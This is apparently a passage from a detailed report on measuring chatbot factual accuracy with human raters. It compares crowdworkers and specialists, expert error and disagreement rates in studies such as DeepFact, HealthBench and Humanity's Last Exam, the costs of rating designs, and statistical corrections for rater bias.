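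When the scientists answered "unsure", Mitchener and colleagues clarified any statements that were badly worded or incomplete and asked for a definite verdict. This was a sensible way to restore missing context, but readers of the original report would have seen the unclear version. At 79.4% accuracy, a typical section of 25 claims would contain about five that the scientists rejected.

### A doctorate or the right field

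The scientists in these studies had advanced knowledge, but it is less clear that they needed a doctorate. Skarlinski and colleagues call their graders "expert researchers". They required a doctorate, or enrolment in a doctoral programme, of nine other people, who answered multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. These nine had about a week, could use any online tools except AI, and earned more for correct answers. They got 67.7% right on average, so doctoral training in biology did not make them reliable across the whole field.

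GPQA, a set of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, allows a more direct comparison of people inside and outside a field. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web.

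Each question had four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%:

0.12 + 0.88/4 = 0.34 and 0.53 + 0.47/4 ≈ 0.65

The gap is large partly because GPQA's questions were written to be hard to answer with a web search. Many sentences in a chatbot's reply are much easier to look up. GPQA's best-known subset, Diamond, would exaggerate the gap further, because it includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Developers now use these questions mainly to test models, which have improved greatly since GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. The human results still suggest that general ability and a search engine are a poor substitute for knowing the field.

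In Nakamura and colleagues' study, doctoral students matched subject specialists on the easier political science texts, but they had written rules and the full text in front of them, so they needed little outside knowledge. Matching raters closely to the subject should matter more when they have to judge whether a statement about the world is true.

Self-declared expertise is a poor way to find such a match. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, it made almost no difference among the Prolific workers. The local students scored higher, although nearly all of them spoke English as a second language. The researcher had chosen them for their high performance in linguistics classes. One student got 95.7% right, the best score of all 73 people. But there were only seven students, and the difference between them and the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

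Selecting people by their performance also worked fairly well in the pronoun study. The researcher excluded those who did badly on a few items that required extra context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5%. That average exaggerates the benefit of selection, because the researcher chose people by their scores on the same items. A fair test would use one set of items to choose people and another to measure their accuracy. Even so, the result suggests that a short test in the subject could find good raters who would be missed by asking about credentials.

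The pronoun result is also a warning for studies that recruit experts on the same platform, as Malaviya and colleagues did. They required their experts to write challenging technical questions from their field and checked the questions for relevance. That was harder to pass than ticking a box, though chatbots have since made it easier. A first-author publication is easier to verify, but it doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts either. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' specialists, working in their own areas, got only 60.8% of the hidden known-answer items right.

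None of these studies compares people who know a field but have no doctorate with people who have a doctorate in a different field. The evidence favours matching raters to answers by field, but only such a comparison could show how much the degree adds.

### Knowledge and procedure

Expertise and claim-level checking could help in different ways. Claim-level checking makes the rater consider every sentence, while expertise makes them more likely to recognise an error in a sentence they consider. The chance of catching an error is then

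share of sentences considered × chance of recognising an error

Suppose a lay rater who gives an overall score considers 25% of the sentences properly and recognises 40% of the errors in them, while a specialist considers 60% and recognises 80%. The table shows how many errors each would catch.

| Rater | One overall score | Verdict on every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | 10% | 40% |
| Specialist | 48% | 80% |

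With these invented figures, comparing the lay rater's overall score with the specialist's sentence-by-sentence verdicts would show an improvement from 10% to 80%. Because both the rater and the task change, that comparison alone wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the specialist's knowledge. Replacing the rater adds about 40 percentage points, and changing the task adds about 30.

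To separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the task, researchers need all four combinations of the two. Freitag and colleagues' translation study had every combination except crowdworkers marking errors, and its ranking depended much more on who did the rating than on the task. This is good evidence for the value of skilled raters. It is weaker evidence about claim-level checking of a chatbot's answer, because the professionals scored one short segment at a time and so already had to consider the whole text.

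Wu and Aji varied the raters and the task, but each of their accuracy ratings covered a whole answer, so raters could overlook individual sentences. In the evaluations of ExpertQA, PaperQA2 and Kosmos, specialists judged separate statements, but no lay raters did the same task.

Checking each claim separately is probably not enough on its own, since Roitero and colleagues' crowdworkers judged political claims one at a time and still accepted many false ones.

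In a clean experiment, researchers would plant errors in a set of answers and randomly assign both lay raters and specialists to give either an overall judgement or a verdict on each sentence. All raters would need the same access to evidence and the same amount of time. Checking every sentence usually takes longer, and an extra 20 minutes might help a rater catch more errors under either procedure.

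## How often specialists are wrong or disagree

When a specialist checks an answer sentence by sentence, their verdict usually becomes the gold label, so nobody finds out if it is wrong. If a second specialist disagrees, neither has necessarily made a mistake, because the claim may be unclear or the evidence may be divided. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found all of these problems when they rechecked the labels in older collections of claims.

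One label wrongly accepted the statement that an in-memory database "does not persist data on disk", although many of them do. Another depended on how the reader understood the claim, because "Lawson was first established in 1975" is true of the Japanese company but not of the American dairy store that the name comes from, which dates from 1939. A third label accepted that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events. A 2011 study had found this, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease.

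More careful checking would have corrected the database label, and adding "in Japan" would settle the Lawson claim. A fair label for the ADHD claim would have to show that the evidence is mixed. Rater mistakes, ambiguous wording and mixed evidence can all lower agreement, so counting only the mistakes requires items whose correct answers are already known.

### Hidden errors in familiar subjects

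Huang and colleagues hid such items in research reports that AI systems had written about the raters' own fields. They call the raters "PhD-level" specialists, but their recruitment rules required enrolled doctoral students with first-author publications and peer-review experience. They preferred students because, in pilot work, more senior researchers had often been less attentive to fine detail. The test set had 15 reports, three per rater, which implies only five raters. The reports covered five fields, including public health and control theory.

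About a quarter of the claims were known-answer items. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance, they swapped the two studies credited with the findings. In another, they changed the frequency of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main one. For the true items, they chose narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported.

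The raters knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden items correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

Most of the wrong verdicts were probably mistakes rather than reasonable differences of opinion. About a month after the work ended, the researchers showed the raters the hidden items and explained how they had made them. The raters accepted 99.3% of the intended verdicts. The explanation probably made it easier to agree, but the raters would have been unlikely to accept so many if the answers were in dispute.

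A second rater might not have caught the mistakes. In the pilot work, raters were slower and less reliable even when the subject was only slightly outside their speciality, such as when someone who trained language models checked a report on models that retrieve documents. Raters outside their speciality also often deferred to the first rater, which could raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

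### Why 60.8% isn't ordinary accuracy

The researchers had altered 120 of the 143 hidden items to make them false, and the other 23 were true. Rejecting every item would have scored 84%, and accepting every item would have scored 16%. The score therefore depends mostly on how many errors the raters missed.

A score of 60.8% means the raters gave 87 correct verdicts on 143 items. They caught 64 of the 120 false items (53%) if they accepted all 23 true ones, and 87 (73%) if they rejected every true one. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the altered claims.

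Their accuracy on an ordinary report could be much higher, because most of its claims are true. Leaving out the altered items, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. Suppose the raters accept 90% of true claims. To score 60.8% on the hidden items, they would have to catch about 55% of the false ones. On the ordinary mix, they would then be right

0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.81

of the time. They would still miss nearly half of the false claims, and natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

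### Judging a checker's evidence

The raters did much better when they could check their verdicts against evidence from an automatic checker. After the solo round, the checker searched the web and gave a verdict on each claim, with reasons. If it disagreed with the current verdict, the rater compared the evidence on both sides and decided whether to change the verdict. Huang and colleagues, who call this procedure Audit-then-Score, did not tell the raters how good the checker was, but warned them that both its verdicts and their own included errors.

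The researchers repeated this twice with stronger checkers. The first two checkers used GPT-4.1 and the third used GPT-5. The raters' accuracy on the hidden items rose to about 80%, then 86% and finally 90.9%. By the end, the raters missed at most 13 of the 120 altered claims.

The table shows what happened to the hidden items when a rater reviewed a checker's verdict.

| Rater alone | Checker | Rater after review | Share of items |
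|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The raters were right on about 80% of the items after review, so the table must describe only the first of the three reviews, not the full rise to 90.9%. In that review, the checker corrected the raters on 22.4% of the items and misled them on 2.8%.

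When the raters and the checker disagreed, the raters corrected 80% of their own mistakes and kept 83% of their correct verdicts. But on 11.2% of the items, both were wrong. Because they agreed, these items were not reviewed, and the mistakes remained until a later checker gave a different verdict.

### How much of the gain belongs to the checkers

The first checker alone was right on about 73% of the hidden items, so replacing the raters with it would have raised the score by 12 percentage points. The raters added nearly eight more points by choosing well between its verdicts and their own.

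It is harder to tell what caused the rest of the rise, from 80% to 90.9%, because the checkers were improving but the raters were also returning to familiar reports. The raters spent about half as long on the three reviews combined as on the solo round, and some might have found their own mistakes in that time without help. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a group that reviewed its own verdicts without a checker.

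Another experiment suggests that some of the gain doesn't require a specialist. Huang and colleagues had automatic checkers review one another's verdicts, and in every pairing the result was more accurate than the reviewed checker alone. It made little difference whether the stronger checker reviewed the weaker one or the reverse. The improvement may come from two separate searches finding more evidence than one, as long as the reviewer can recognise the better argument.

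People still caught errors that the checkers missed. In a computer science report, the best checker design accepted a sentence that described several question sets as "multi-hop", meaning that each answer requires facts from more than one place. A human rater noticed that questions in one of the sets, Natural Questions, mostly require a single fact. In another report, the checker accepted a claim because the cited paper made the same claim. The human rater checked the original work and found that the cited paper had misdescribed it.

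### Answer keys that experts wrote

Huang and colleagues also compared their checker with verdicts that Malaviya and colleagues had collected from experts. They sampled 100 sentences that the experts had called definitely correct and 100 they had called definitely incorrect. The checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 verdicts. In 14 of the 90, the sentence contained nothing to verify, such as a suggestion to narrow down the question. New specialists judged 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28.

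This is strong evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate for the original experts. The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels, unlike the original data, and nobody rechecked the labels that the checker agreed with. The new specialists could also use search engines and language models, so they may have repeated some of the checker's mistakes.

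A better-known dispute concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists, each meant to have one clear, verifiable answer. FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions using its PaperQA2 system and human experts, and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that, for the 321 questions without images, published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

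The test's organisers (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They had several experts review samples of questions and let the question writers defend their answers. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how they counted objections.

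A reviewer who disagrees with all the others may have noticed an error they missed, or may not know the relevant evidence. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the official answer. Some questions drew on their writers' own experiments, which outsiders could not easily check in the literature.

These figures are a poor estimate of how often specialists are wrong in general, because the selection process favoured questions whose official answers were wrong. The organisers accepted a question only if leading language models failed to give the official answer, with a small allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. A model can fail either because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong.

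Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the others. The filter removes those 80% but keeps nearly all the questions with wrong answers. The share of accepted questions with wrong answers is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.21

or about four times the original rate. Human reviewers removed some of them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes.

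Later reviews found both wrong answers and faulty questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a medical question about an eye-movement palsy whose official answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers. The researchers also dropped 11 of the 90 questions in their main set, some because they were self-contradictory or didn't give enough information to determine one answer. A better specialist could correct the wrong answers, but the faulty questions needed rewriting.

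### Doctors with the same text in front of them

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two medical doctors checked AI-written conclusions against the same evidence, which removed one source of disagreement. For each fact in a conclusion, they decided whether a published review of the research supported it, contradicted it or did neither. They spent about six minutes per fact and gave the same verdict 69.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52.

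The doctors had to judge only what the review said, so scientific controversy can't explain why they disagreed on the other 30.9% of facts. If each fact had one correct label, at least one doctor was wrong in every disagreement. That puts their average error rate at 15% or more, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake. Some of the facts may have been ambiguous, in which case not every disagreement involved a mistake. A third doctor settled the disputes.

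The doctors agreed more often, 83.2% of the time, when they chose between only two labels to mark whether the AI's conclusion included a given fact from the review. Fewer labels leave less room for disagreement, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the doctors were more accurate.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a much larger set of medical judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer health questions. In this set, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no decisions about whether an answer met a written criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were "yes", much of the agreement could be chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

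Many of the criteria required professional judgement rather than a check of the facts. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30.0% of cases, on criteria about whether the chatbot had sought enough context. The 22.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often physicians would disagree about whether a medical claim is true.

The data helps distinguish between unclear questions and unsettled medicine as sources of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which conversations involved uncertainty and what caused it. The table shows how often the raters disagreed in each group.

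| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical evidence is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Missing information roughly doubled the rate of disagreement between doctors, while unsettled medical evidence made almost no difference. This may be because two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a chatbot should admit the evidence is uncertain. But if the patient's age or symptoms are missing, each doctor may imagine a different patient.

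Better questions would probably remove only some of the disagreement, since these categories explained just 3.4% of its variation. Unusually strict or lenient physicians also contributed little, since removing the votes of the seven most atypical physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Some disagreement may come from doctors who would change their own verdicts on another day. Nobody in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how often this happens. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For one borderline type of abnormality, their second diagnosis matched the first only 53% of the time.

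### Different ideas of a good report

When specialists choose the better of two reports, there may be no correct choice. Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, had two specialists judge each of 600 pairs of research reports on computer science questions. The two specialists agreed on the winner, or on a tie, in 55.0% of pairs.

In many of the other pairs, one specialist probably had a preference and the other declared a tie. Counting each such case as half an agreement could raise agreement to 77.5% at most, so the paper's figure of 82.9% probably counts them as full agreements. If so, the specialists chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs.

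Agreement was also lower when the reports were similar in quality. It was 55.3% for two leading systems and 73.1% for a strong system and a weak one. The same raters can therefore look more or less reliable depending on which systems they compare.

The specialists also had different priorities. Hwang and colleagues compared each specialist's overall preferences with their separate ratings for qualities such as coverage and citations. One specialist's choices followed coverage and relevance most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Two people could therefore notice the same unsupported claim and still prefer different reports. Length can add to the differences, since experts in Wu and Aji's experiment also favoured longer answers.

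Hwang and colleagues cite *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, by Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), as earlier evidence that an automatic score can match people's overall preferences without reflecting what experts look for. If one specialist prefers a complete answer and another prefers a well-sourced one, adding a third specialist can produce a majority without resolving the disagreement.

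### Specialists near to a topic and deep in it

Hwang and colleagues also compared near experts, who chose from existing questions, with deep experts, who wrote their own. The same four specialists took part in both conditions, and a fifth joined for the second. For each quality, the table shows how often a language model judge agreed with the specialist about which of two reports was better, or that they were tied.

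| Quality | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the topic | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims with full support from their citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four scores | 66.7% | 58.7% |

The rise from 43.3% to 54.7% is in how well the model's judgements of relevance matched the specialists'. It doesn't show that the deep experts agreed with each other more or judged facts more accurately. It is also weak evidence about the model, because the rank correlation between the model's relevance scores and the specialists' fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

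The model agreed with near experts more than with deep experts, both on the average of the four scores and on overall preferences (65.0% against 57.3%). The researchers suggest that the model knows enough to judge a report as a general researcher would, but can't reproduce the expectations of someone who works on the exact topic. For example, a deep expert may know that a claim needs three particular papers to support it, while the model and a near expert would both accept one. This would fit the fall from 63.3% to 53.3% for claims with full support.

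The explanation is plausible, but with only 60 pairs of reports for the near experts and 75 for the deep experts, chance alone could produce differences as large as those in the table. The questions also differed, and the researchers had to replace one of the systems that wrote the reports.

A follow-up gives clearer evidence that near experts were easier to persuade. The researchers returned to 151 passages where the model and the specialist had disagreed about relevance, and showed the specialist the model's reasons when it had given any. Near and deep experts kept their original answers about equally often, in only 15% to 17% of cases. Near experts were more likely to switch to the model's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004). The experts switched after the original ratings, so this can't explain why the model had matched near experts better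 in those ratings. It is another reason for raters, especially those working slightly outside their topic, to record a verdict before they see a model's.

Some disagreements about citations arose because the specialists and the model had chosen different claims to check. In another follow-up, 15 researchers in artificial intelligence and language processing judged 80 claims that the model had also judged. They agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model judged the claim fully supported and the researcher did not.

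## What each design costs and what the money buys

Specialists cost far more than crowdworkers and still miss errors. Whether they are worth the money depends on how much checking a given sum buys and how accurate the result is likely to be.

### What researchers paid

The table shows what five studies paid. Where a study gave only an hourly rate or a total, the price and time per item are estimates.

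| Study and year | What the money bought | Price | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, 2023 | One crowdworker scores a pair of answers | £0.30 | – |
| Same study | One crowdworker checks a pair for errors | £0.60 | Under 3 minutes |
| Gienapp and colleagues, 2025 | One crowdworker answers one question about a pair | $0.06 | About 14 seconds |
| Same study | Five crowdworkers' combined verdict on that question | $0.30 | About 70 seconds |
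| Niwa and colleagues, 2026 | Three professional annotators judge one claim | $7.50 | 9 minutes |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2026 | One specialist ranks three reports | About $25 | 45–50 minutes |
| Same study | One specialist ranks three reports and rates each quality separately | About $47 | 90 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 (DeepFact) | Specialist work on one claim, including later reviews | About $13 | About 25 minutes |
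| Same study | An automatic checker judges one claim | $1.16 | – |

These prices cover very different amounts of work. Gienapp and colleagues paid six cents for the answer to one of seven questions about a pair of responses, such as which was easier to follow. None of the seven was about factual accuracy. A worker who answered all seven earned about $0.37 per pair, close to the £0.30 that Hosking and colleagues paid for a pair of overall scores.

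The $7.50 bought three verdicts, at $2.50 each, from native Japanese speakers at a professional annotation firm. Niwa and colleagues don't describe them as specialists in medicine, nuclear energy or the other subjects of the claims. The firm charged $14,632 for 294 hours of work, or about $50 an hour, though the annotators may have received less. A program had already collected the evidence, so the annotators didn't have to search for it.

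Checking every claim in an answer is expensive. The answers in that study averaged 11.3 claims, so checking a whole answer cost about $85. Four of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could check an answer for about £1.20.

The DeepFact estimate assumes a rate of about $30 an hour for all of the 400-plus hours spent on 944 claims, although some of the work was done in-house. The time per claim also varied widely, and a single difficult claim could take hours. At $1.16 per claim, the automatic checker could judge all 944 for about $1,100, compared with at least $12,000 for human raters.

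Overall preferences are also expensive to collect from specialists. Hwang and colleagues had two specialists rank each of 200 sets of three reports, which would have taken about 317 hours and cost $9,800. Rating each quality separately took about twice as long per set but produced direct judgements of whether citations supported the claims.

### What specialists cost in late 2026

Some AI companies now pay specialists much more than these studies did. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, the medians for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

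Generalists are cheaper than experts. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI labs, offers $50 to $60 an hour in its job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Applicants need either a recent or in-progress master's degree, or a bachelor's degree and two to three years' experience.

Advertised rates are a rough guide to the cost of checking facts, because many of these jobs also involve writing questions and training material. The highest rates are unusual. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, which an attorney on $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes.

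A specialist who charged $300 an hour and spent 25 minutes on each claim would cost $125 per claim, nearly 17 times what Niwa and colleagues paid for three annotators.

### Bias and sampling error

An estimate of a model's error rate can be wrong because the raters are biased or because they checked too few claims. The two sources of error combine as

expected squared error = bias² + sampling variance

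Bias is the difference between the true error rate and the rate the raters would report on average. Sampling variance is the random variation from checking a limited number of claims. If raters report an error rate of q on average, the variance after n independent checks is q(1 − q)/n.

Suppose the true rate is 20.3%, the share of ordinary answers that Hosking and colleagues themselves marked as factually wrong. That was a share of answers, but it is also realistic for claims, since Niwa and colleagues' annotators rejected 21% of the claims that received a clear verdict. With 100 unbiased checks, the standard error is

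√(0.203 × 0.797 / 100) ≈ 0.040

or 4 percentage points. At $7.50 each, the checks cost $750. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks and costs $3,000.

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked only 4.3% of the ordinary answers as wrong, so their bias in this example would be 16 percentage points. The table compares the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error), also in percentage points.

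| Number of checks | Unbiased checks | Cost at $7.50 each | Crowd that reports 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15.2 | $53 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | $750 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | $7,500 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | $75,000 | 16.0 |

Seven unbiased checks are too few to be very useful, but their typical error is still smaller than that of 10,000 crowd ratings. Almost all of the crowd's error is bias, and extra ratings reduce only sampling variance.

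Real specialists are biased too. Their average reading depends on the true error rate e, the share c of false claims they catch and the share f of true claims they wrongly reject:

reading = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose specialists catch 55% of false claims and wrongly reject 10% of true ones, as in the earlier example based on DeepFact. If 20% of a model's claims are false, they will report 19%, which is nearly right only because the false alarms almost offset the missed errors. If 5% of the claims are false, they will report about 12%, and if 40% are false, they will report 28%. A rating process that looks accurate for one model can therefore be quite inaccurate for a model that makes fewer or more errors.

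### When a biased crowd still ranks models correctly

A developer who only wants to know which model is more accurate can tolerate some kinds of bias. The formula for the average reading can be rearranged as

reading = f + e × (c − f)

If c and f are the same for every model, and raters reject false claims more often than true ones, a model with more errors will have a higher measured error rate. With enough ratings, the models will be ranked correctly, but the gaps between them will look too small.

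The crowd can even cost less in this case. Suppose one model gives wrong answers 10% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the crowd catches 21% of the wrong answers with no false alarms. It will then mark 2.1% of the first model's answers and 4.2% of the second's as wrong. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the crowd must rate about 550 answers from each model, while unbiased checkers need about 100. At Hosking and colleagues' rates, the crowd would cost about £1,300 in total, while checking every claim in the smaller sample at $7.50 per claim would cost about $17,000.

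This fails when the catch rate depends on tone. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the crowd caught about 57% of flawed answers when the tone was cautious but only 9% when it was assertive. At those rates, if a cautious model is wrong 10% of the time and an assertive one 20%, the crowd will report error rates of 5.7% and 1.8%. With 100 answers from each model, it will rank the worse one first about nine times in ten. With 1,000, it will do so almost every time, so paying for more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

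A developer can test for this by planting similar false claims in each model's answers, written in that model's usual style, and comparing how many the crowd catches. The crowd may catch similar shares for two versions of a model that write in the same way. Comparing a model before and after preference training is riskier, because training can change how persuasive its wrong answers are.

The developer could also use the measured rates to correct the crowd's reading:

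estimated error rate = (reading − f)/(c − f)

If raters report an error rate of 4.3%, catch 21% of errors, and raise no false alarms, the estimated true error rate is about 20%. The estimate would be 29% if they caught 15% of errors and 14% if they caught 30%, so the developer would need many planted errors to measure the catch rate precisely.

### Screening claims before experts see them

A crowd or an automatic checker can save money by screening every claim and passing only the suspicious ones to experts. Huang and colleagues' checker wrongly rejected about 12% of supported claims when it ran on GPT-4.1. Its other published scores imply that it caught roughly three-quarters of unsupported claims.

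Suppose it screens 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and does equally well. It would flag 150 false claims and 96 true ones. Screening would cost $1,160, and expert checks of the 246 flagged claims would cost $1,845 at $7.50 each, about $3,000 in total. Having experts check every claim would cost $7,500.

The experts never see the other 50 false claims. A developer who counts only the errors the experts confirm will therefore report an error rate of 15% instead of 20%, even if the experts make no mistakes. This makes screening good for finding errors to fix but poor for measuring how many there are. A crowd that catches only 21% of errors would be a much worse screen, missing 158 of the 200.

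Cheaper screening can also miss more errors. When Huang and colleagues had the checker judge ten related claims together, the cost per claim fell from $1.16 to $0.21 and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from accepting unsupported claims. The share of these that the checker caught fell to about 60%, while it rejected supported claims no more often than before.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

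Experts can remove the cheaper raters' bias by checking a random sample of all the claims, including those that looked fine. The developer uses the difference between the two sets of verdicts on the sample to adjust the total:

corrected rate = average cheap verdict on all claims + average of (expert verdict − cheap verdict) on the sample

Each verdict counts as 1 if the rater rejects the claim and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference when the cheap verdicts come from a model.

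In the same example, the checker rejects 246 of the 1,000 claims, or 24.6%. If accurate experts check a random 100 of those claims, they will reject 20 on average, compared with 24.6 for the checker. Adding the average difference of −4.6 percentage points to the checker's rate gives a corrected rate of 20%, and the developer can make this correction without knowing why the checker was wrong.

Removing the bias doesn't guarantee good value. The table assumes that experts are unbiased and charge $7.50 per claim.

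| Design | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 automatic verdicts | $1,160 | 4.8 points |
| 100 expert checks | $750 | 4.0 points |
| Both, with the correction above | $1,910 | 3.8 points |
| Both, with less weight on the checker | $1,910 | 3.3 points |
| 255 expert checks | $1,910 | 2.5 points |

In the fourth row, the developer multiplies every automatic verdict by about 0.54 in both parts of the formula so the checker's mistakes add less noise. Even then, the developer would do better spending all the money on experts.

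The combined design is worthwhile when experts are expensive or the checker is good. In this example, it is as precise as about 144 expert checks, so the $1,160 spent on automatic verdicts saves 44 of them, which pays off only if an expert check costs more than about $26. At $125 per claim, the net saving would be about $4,300. With a checker that caught 95% of false claims and wrongly rejected 2% of true ones, the typical error would fall to 2.0 points, and the combined design would be the better choice even at $7.50.

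A crowd that catches only 21% of errors would help little, because its verdicts predict the experts' verdicts poorly. Adding them would reduce the sampling variance by about 18% at best.

The correction can't remove the experts' own bias, since it treats their verdicts as correct. The developer needs a separate random sample for each model if the models write differently, because a correction estimated from cautious answers would leave much of the bias in the ratings of assertive ones.

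### Paying experts only for disputes

DeepFact's specialists first judged every claim, then reviewed only those whose current verdict differed from an automatic checker's. This saved more labour with each review, as the number of test claims needing a specialist's attention fell from 361 of 621 in the first to 247 in the second and 182 in the third.

Huang and colleagues' time records imply that settling a disputed claim took about 55% as long as a new claim in the first review and 30% as long in the next two. The three reviews took up 34.5% of the specialists' time on the test set.

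The researchers also used the recorded decisions to estimate the final accuracy if specialists had reviewed only a random share of the disputes in every round. On the hidden known-answer items, accuracy would have been 89.5% with three-quarters of the disputes reviewed, 85.3% with half and 76.2% with a quarter, compared with 90.9% with all of them reviewed. A developer could therefore skip some disputes with little loss of accuracy, but not most of them.

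A stricter rule changed a verdict only if both a specialist and an automatic reviewer agreed. It raised accuracy from 86% to 88% after the second review but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% after the third. Requiring a second approval blocked some good corrections along with the bad ones.

None of these rules catches a mistake that the specialist and the checker share. To estimate how many of these mistakes remain, the organisers can have another expert check a random sample of the undisputed claims. If the expert finds no wrong verdicts in a sample of 50, up to about 6% of the undisputed verdicts could still be wrong (at 95% confidence), or nearly 50 in a set of 800.

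Niwa and colleagues used a cheaper kind of second check. Two more annotators judged 50 claims using the passages the first group had relied on, and both matched the existing label on 94% of them. Reusing the passages saves time, but it can't reveal contrary evidence that the first group missed.

### Costs beyond the hourly rate

A study costs more than the pay for its finished ratings. At $0.06 per judgement, Gienapp and colleagues would have paid workers about $2,480 for the judgements they kept, but the total cost was $3,673, or about $0.08 per judgement. Pilot studies, platform fees and tax help explain the difference.

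Quality checks also take up paid time. In DeepFact, 143 of the 621 test claims had known answers, so 23% of the first-round verdicts served to check the raters rather than the reports. The researchers also had to confirm by hand that each altered claim was false.

Good specialists are scarce because their knowledge is narrow and goes out of date. In DeepFact's pilot work, someone who had moved to a neighbouring area of AI could be less familiar with recent papers in their old one. Finding one suitable rater for a topic is therefore hard, and finding two who can check each other is harder. Candidates who met the publication and reviewing requirements also had to complete a short practice task on the definitions.

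Mercor's advertisement for generalists describes a lighter process: a résumé, a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a short paid test. This may be enough for general research, but a three-minute interview is too short to show whether someone can spot an error in a specialised medical answer.

Specialists also get tired. Huang and colleagues found that raters concentrated well on the first several claims but got worse as they worked through a long report. Partly for this reason, the team had specialists check only a sample of each report. It also built an interface that let raters stop and resume later. A specialist who works through a whole report in one sitting may cost less to schedule, but the later verdicts will probably be less reliable.

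### Raters who ask a chatbot

A developer that pays for human judgement may get a chatbot's instead. In an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that employers had fired several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 22 September). One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said people used AI "all the time".

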